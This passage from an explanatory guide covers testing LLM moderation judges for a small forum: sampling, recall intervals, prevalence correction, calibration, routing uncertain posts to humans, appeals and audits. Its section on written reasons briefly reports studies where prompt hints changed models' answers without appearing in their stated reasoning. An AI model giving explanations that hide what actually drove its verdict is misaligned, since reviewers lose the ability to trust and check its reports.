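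A simple test of compliance can also miss differences in quality. In one example from the stress test, a user living in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence. All five OpenAI models refused, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. The judges marked every answer as compliant, so a reward based on that verdict would not have favoured the more helpful refusals.

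The forum could use both approaches for its chatbot. A yes/no rule against encouraging people to share medicine is easy to check and important enough to deserve a large weight. A judge could compare two versions of the rest of the answer on how well they help the user, which would give the chatbot credit for finding the open pharmacy even if nobody had written a rule about it.

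## Checking a judge before relying on it

Published scores can help the asthma forum's owner choose which judges to try. The owner also has to test those judges on the forum's own posts, because a model's accuracy varies greatly between policies and kinds of text.

### Setting up the test

The owner first saves the exact policy, prompt, model version and threshold, because the results apply only to that combination. Next, the owner draws posts at random from several recent weeks. Unlike a sample of reported or removed posts, this sample roughly matches the forum's mix of subjects, languages and violations.

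People should label these posts without seeing the judge's verdicts. In Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara's *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 online workers sorted excerpts from community conversations by theme, and some saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama. Those workers adopted many of the suggestions and mostly felt more confident, but they didn't work any faster. The models scored significantly better against their labels than against labels from people who had seen no suggestions. The themes were open to interpretation, so the effect may be smaller for a clear rule, but suggestions could still easily sway how people label a post like the Mill Street one.

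Two people can label each post and then settle their disagreements, marking the posts for which either answer is reasonable.

### How many posts the test needs

If violations are as common as in the random Bluesky sample, 500 random posts will contain about 14. Suppose the judge catches nine of them. Its measured recall is 64%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 84%, so the forum can't tell whether the judge misses most violations or only a few. The same 500 posts give a much more precise estimate of the false positive rate. If the judge flags 24 of the 486 acceptable posts, the interval runs from 3.3% to 7.2%.

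The table shows how the interval narrows for a judge that catches 80% of the violations in the sample.

| Violations in the sample | 95% interval for recall | Random posts needed at 2.7% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 55% to 93% | about 560 |
| 50 | 67% to 89% | about 1,850 |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | about 3,700 |
| 250 | 75% to 84% | about 9,300 |

At 200 posts a day, the last row would mean labelling every post for more than six weeks.

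The owner can find weaknesses with less effort by adding violating and borderline posts from past removals, and by writing pairs of posts, one just inside and one just outside each exception. The owner should score this set separately. It can show that the judge misreads the pharmacy exception, but not how often that happens in ordinary traffic.

### Sampling more violations and weighting them back

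The owner can also label a larger share of the posts that are likely to be violations, then weight the results to correct for this. Suppose the judge flags 400 of 10,000 posts and passes the other 9,600. People label 200 of the flagged posts and find 110 violations, then label 400 of the passed posts and find two. Each labelled post represents two posts if it was flagged and 24 if it was passed, so the judge caught an estimated 220 violations and missed 48, for a recall of 82%. Without the weights, recall would appear to be 110 out of 112, or 98%.

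The weighted figure is still uncertain because it depends heavily on the two missed violations. The 95% interval for two in 400 implies 13 to 173 missed violations among the 9,600 passed posts, which gives a recall of between 56% and 94%.

Sampling passed posts according to their risk can narrow this range. At Pinterest, a post's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its number of views multiplied by a risk score from the company's other safety models. Dobi and colleagues then divide each result by the post's chance of selection. The risk score affects only which posts get labelled, and a small added constant gives even low-scoring posts some chance of selection. If a few posts carry very large weights, the estimate depends mostly on them, so the team also monitors the *effective sample size*:

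(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For the forum's 600 labelled posts, this comes to about 433.

In *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), taking 60 texts from each tenth of a model's score range, instead of sampling at random, cut the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

If the judge's scores guide which posts people label, the sample may miss the violations that the judge overlooks. In *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data* (2025), researchers looked for missed hate crimes among 1,458,798 police reports that neither the police nor a classifier had marked as hate crimes. They read 200, favouring those with higher classifier scores, and found none. That sample was unlikely to include any kind of hate crime to which the classifier gave very low scores. If the forum's judge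 overlooks offers in long stories, its scores won't lead anyone to them, so some of the labelled posts should be chosen purely at random.

### Separate error rates and repeat tests

A judge's average error rate can hide large differences between kinds of text. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether items a model recommended were in a catalogue. The judge's error rate was 2.3% for the film catalogue MovieLens, 7.5% for Yelp and 21.8% for Amazon.

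The forum should therefore report false positives and false negatives separately for each rule, each language and any group of members that the judge might treat differently. The extra cases are especially useful here, because fourteen violations spread over five rules average fewer than three per rule.

The owner should also run the judge at least three times on the same posts to measure how often its verdicts change between identical runs, and once or twice with a reworded policy to see whether they change more often.

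After any change of model, prompt or policy, the forum should repeat the test and look at the posts whose verdicts changed. If a new model corrects 14 verdicts and introduces six errors, that is only weak evidence that it is better, because two equally accurate models would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. An owner who rewrites the policy after studying the judge's mistakes should test it on new posts, because the new wording may fit the old ones unusually well. Posts also change over time, so Pinterest keeps checking random samples of its model's labels against human judgment.

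### Correcting the measured violation rate

Operators also use judges to estimate how common violations are. Dobi and colleagues report that model labelling cut Pinterest's costs by more than 90%. But when violations are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can badly overstate their rate, because acceptable posts flagged by mistake can outnumber real violations.

The correction needs two numbers. *Sensitivity* is another name for recall. *Specificity* is the share of acceptable posts that the judge passes, or one minus the false positive rate. Flags come from both kinds of post:

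flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which dates from 1978 and was developed for imperfect screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 8% of posts, the true violation rate is (0.08 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 3.5%, and roughly 60% of the judge's flags are wrong.

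Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to model judges and calculate how uncertain the result is. If p is the flagged rate among n posts, θ the corrected rate, and the sensitivity s and specificity c come from m₁ violating and m₀ acceptable labelled posts, the variance of θ is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)².

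Suppose the forum has verdicts on 10,000 posts, and has labelled 100 violating and 200 acceptable posts to measure the judge's errors. The 95% margin is about 3.5 percentage points, so the true rate could be from about zero to 7%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate. With 2,000 labelled acceptable posts, the margin would fall to about 1.3 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first and using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels between violating and acceptable posts.

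Correcting the judge's verdicts may not be worthwhile when violations are rare. If people labelled 300 random posts and counted the violations, the margin would be about 2.1 points, smaller than in the example, where the 300 labels were used to correct the judge. For a judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity, Lee and colleagues' result implies that correction beats direct counting with the same number of labels only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. Correction is more useful if the forum can reuse the same error rates every week.

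Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the correction when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured violation rate, or when the bias approaches the smallest change the team wants to detect. The forum's 5% false positive rate is far above a tenth of its measured 8%, so it would need the correction under this rule.

### When the correction fails

If sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1, the judge flags violating and acceptable posts at nearly the same rate. The denominator is then close to zero, so small measurement errors cause large errors in the corrected rate. Having too few labels can also cause large errors. In the study of recommendations, one catalogue had only three labelled examples for measuring specificity, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

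A negative estimate can also occur by chance when the true rate is low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to compare points from different reviews of scientific papers, sets such estimates to zero. Its judge had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on 164 labelled pairs. The study assumes that these rates hold for all 65,704 pairs, which the labelled pairs can't fully test.

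Error rates measured on one kind of text may be wrong for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used judges to compare two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for one model's answers and 1.38 for the other's. Using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the wrong model was better. The forum could make the same mistake by measuring a judge's error rates on advertisements and applying them to a month of long stories.

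An alternative, *prediction-powered inference*, starts from the violation rate that people found in a labelled sample and adjusts it:

estimate = labelled violation rate + λ × (flagged rate on all posts − flagged rate on the labelled posts).

The number λ is smaller for a less informative judge. In Fiedler's simulations, this method performed better than Rogan–Gladen when judges were poor. But Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the rate of violations in the labelled sample differs from the rate in the traffic, so it suits a random sample rather than one with extra violations.

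Correction can't account for a kind of violation that the judge never detects, so a judge that reports no failures may simply be unable to detect them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure in AI agents that handle transactions. By the paper's calculation, with recall that low, a measured failure rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%. This range is only a rough illustration, because the recall figure counts kinds of failure rather than individual cases.

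### Whether a judge's confidence means anything

A threshold based on how serious each kind of mistake is works only if the judge's probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of posts given a probability of 80% are violations. Researchers usually measure calibration by grouping verdicts by confidence, then averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

Judges tend to be too confident. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets, and even the best had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of more than 11 percentage points. On prompts written to manipulate chatbots, WildGuard had an F1 of 0.93 but a gap of 35 points. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard is one of the most accurate guards but makes many of its mistakes with more than 90% confidence.

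In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) found the same problem in six general-purpose open models, on about 1,400 texts from seven safety datasets. An adjustment called *temperature scaling* reduced the gap by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It divides the judge's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a number T chosen on labelled examples. The best T was 2.7 for OLMo 2 7B, which turns a probability of 99% into 85%, and 9.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, which turns 99% into 62%. The adjustment doesn't change how the texts rank by probability, or any verdict at a threshold of 0.5.

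Half of the texts in Hu's test were harmful, so the adjusted probabilities wouldn't suit a platform where violations are rare. A correct probability of 80% in the test would correspond to about 10% on a platform where 2.7% of posts were violations, if violating and acceptable posts otherwise looked the same as in the test. The forum should therefore choose T on posts with its own prevalence of violations, or weight the labelled posts to match it.

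Some judges' scores leave little room to adjust the threshold for flagging text. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard that reasoned before answering gave 99.8% of its scores at the very ends of the scale. At a false positive rate of 1%, it kept about a tenth of its recall. If a commercial model doesn't reveal its probabilities, an operator can ask it for a confidence rating. In Hu's tests, these ratings matched accuracy better on average than the probabilities did, but were worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

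### Sending uncertain posts to people

Even poorly calibrated confidence can be useful if the judge is less confident when it is wrong. An operator can then let the judge decide the posts it is confident about and send the rest to moderators. The share that the judge decides is its *coverage*. The table shows Hu's results when each model decided only the half of the texts it was most confident about.

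| | Error rate on all texts | Error rate on the most confident half |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32.2% | 24.7% |

These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and half the texts were harmful, so the error rates don't predict how often a current model would err on a platform. The differences between models still matter. Qwen and OLMo had almost identical calibration gaps before any adjustment, but sending some cases to human review made Qwen's remaining verdicts about three times as reliable and helped OLMo much less. Accuracy figures also need to be reported with coverage, the share of cases the model decides, because a guard can look very accurate by deciding only a small share of easy cases, as *UniGuard* (2026) points out.

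The cost of review determines how many posts the judge should send to moderators. As in the earlier threshold rule, p is the probability of a violation, a the harm of a wrongful removal and b the harm of a miss. If a review costs r and moderators are always right, the judge should pass a post without review if pb < r and remove it without review if (1 − p)a < r. With a = 1, b = 4 and r = 0.2, the judge would pass posts with a probability below 0.05, remove those above 0.8, and send the rest to moderators.

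Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a simple model to predict when a moderation judge was wrong. It used the judge's probabilities, its stated confidence, and whether it had called the evidence or the policy's definition inconclusive. With GPT-4o mini on OpenAI's moderation dataset, the expected cost of mistakes and reviews fell from $127 with no human review to $38 when the method sent 16% of verdicts to people. A threshold based on probabilities alone sent at least 37% to people and cost at least $132. On videos, the method helped some judges but raised the cost for Qwen3 32B from $42 to $47. The researchers fixed the number of mistakes in each test set, so savings on real traffic could differ considerably.

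The two "inconclusive" answers also help people decide what to do next. If the evidence is missing, a moderator can look for it, perhaps by reading the rest of the thread. If the definition is unclear, the policy's owner may need to revise the policy, since the same question will come up again.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to set a confidence threshold for accepting a judge's verdicts, so that the accepted verdicts agree with people at least as often as the operator requires. On a labelled sample, they start with a very high threshold and lower it step by step. At each step, they calculate an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement, and they stop before that limit exceeds the target. Even if the judge makes no mistakes on the sample, it takes 22 labelled, accepted verdicts to show with 90% confidence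 that the error rate is below 10%, and 230 to show that it is below 1%.

The researchers tested the method on choosing the better of two summaries, with a target of 90% agreement. Their cascade of three models decided 55.7% of the cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials. When they instead accepted GPT-4's choice whenever it gave a probability of at least 90%, it decided 89.6% of the cases but met the target in only 42% of trials.

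Much of the coverage came from a better measure of confidence. The researchers showed the judge a few labels from each of several people, asked it to answer as each person might, and averaged the probabilities. On one dataset, this cut GPT-4 Turbo's calibration gap from 22 percentage points to under 10.

The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the labelled ones, and it covers only overall agreement. On a forum where 97.3% of posts are acceptable, a judge that passed everything would meet a 90% agreement target. The forum should therefore set separate limits for wrong removals and missed violations, and keep reviewing a random sample of the posts that the judge passed with high confidence.

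### What written reasons can show

A judge's explanation can help a moderator review a verdict quickly. If the judge writes that a post offers an inhaler for sale, the moderator can check whether it does. But the explanation may not describe what caused the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises experiments in which hints in the prompt changed models' answers but often went unmentioned in their written reasoning.

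The forum's owner can test the judge's explanation by changing the fact it cites. If the explanation for flagging a post is that the member offered to hand over medicine, the owner can replace the offer with a note about a pharmacy's stock and run the judge again. If the judge still flags the post, something else probably caused the verdict. The owner may find the cause by changing details the explanation doesn't mention, such as the member's username or dialect.

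### What appeals add

Appeals can reveal mistakes that a small test would miss, and members can supply context the judge never had. When moderators restore a post, they can record whether the judge misread it, lacked information or followed an unclear rule, then add the post to the set of difficult cases.

However, the share of appeals that succeed may differ from the judge's error rate. Suppose the forum removes 1,000 posts, 50 members appeal and moderators restore 30 of the posts. At least 3% of the removals were wrong, but the 60% success rate is weak evidence of how many of the other 950 were wrong. Some members may have accepted that they broke the rule, and others may have given up. Checking a random sample of the removals that weren't appealed would give a better estimate.

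Appeals also reveal almost nothing about missed violations, because people don't appeal when their own violating posts stay up. Reports from other members can help, but people don't always report violating content, especially if they were looking for it. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and the prevalence of violations.

The person deciding an appeal should ideally read the post before seeing the judge's reasons, since model suggestions can sway people. If the same judge decides the appeal, it may repeat any mistake it made the first time.

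### What outsiders ask to see

Members of a large platform can't run most of these checks themselves. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announces research into how companies should use such systems. Meta created the Board to review Meta's moderation decisions and has given it early, confidential access to the company's new language-model system. The Board seeks evidence on how these systems compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when they should pass cases to people, how companies should explain decisions and handle appeals, and how to test and audit the systems. It had earlier called for independent oversight of Meta's transition and for enough data to assess performance.

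The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, made more specific proposals in July 2026. It wants companies to disclose when and how they use automation, audit it regularly for bias, check outside suppliers in the same way, and publish the results of human-rights assessments. It wants auditors to pay particular attention to vulnerable groups, conflict zones and languages with little training data. It also wants human moderators to decide appeals promptly, and companies to use automation to help moderators rather than replace them.

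Citing leaked Meta documents, EFF says that older software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. That could mean that 77% of the deleted posts were acceptable or, far worse, that the software deleted 77% of the acceptable posts it checked. Outsiders could tell which it was if companies published, for each language, the numbers of correct flags, wrong flags, correct passes and missed violations, along with how they chose and labelled the sample.
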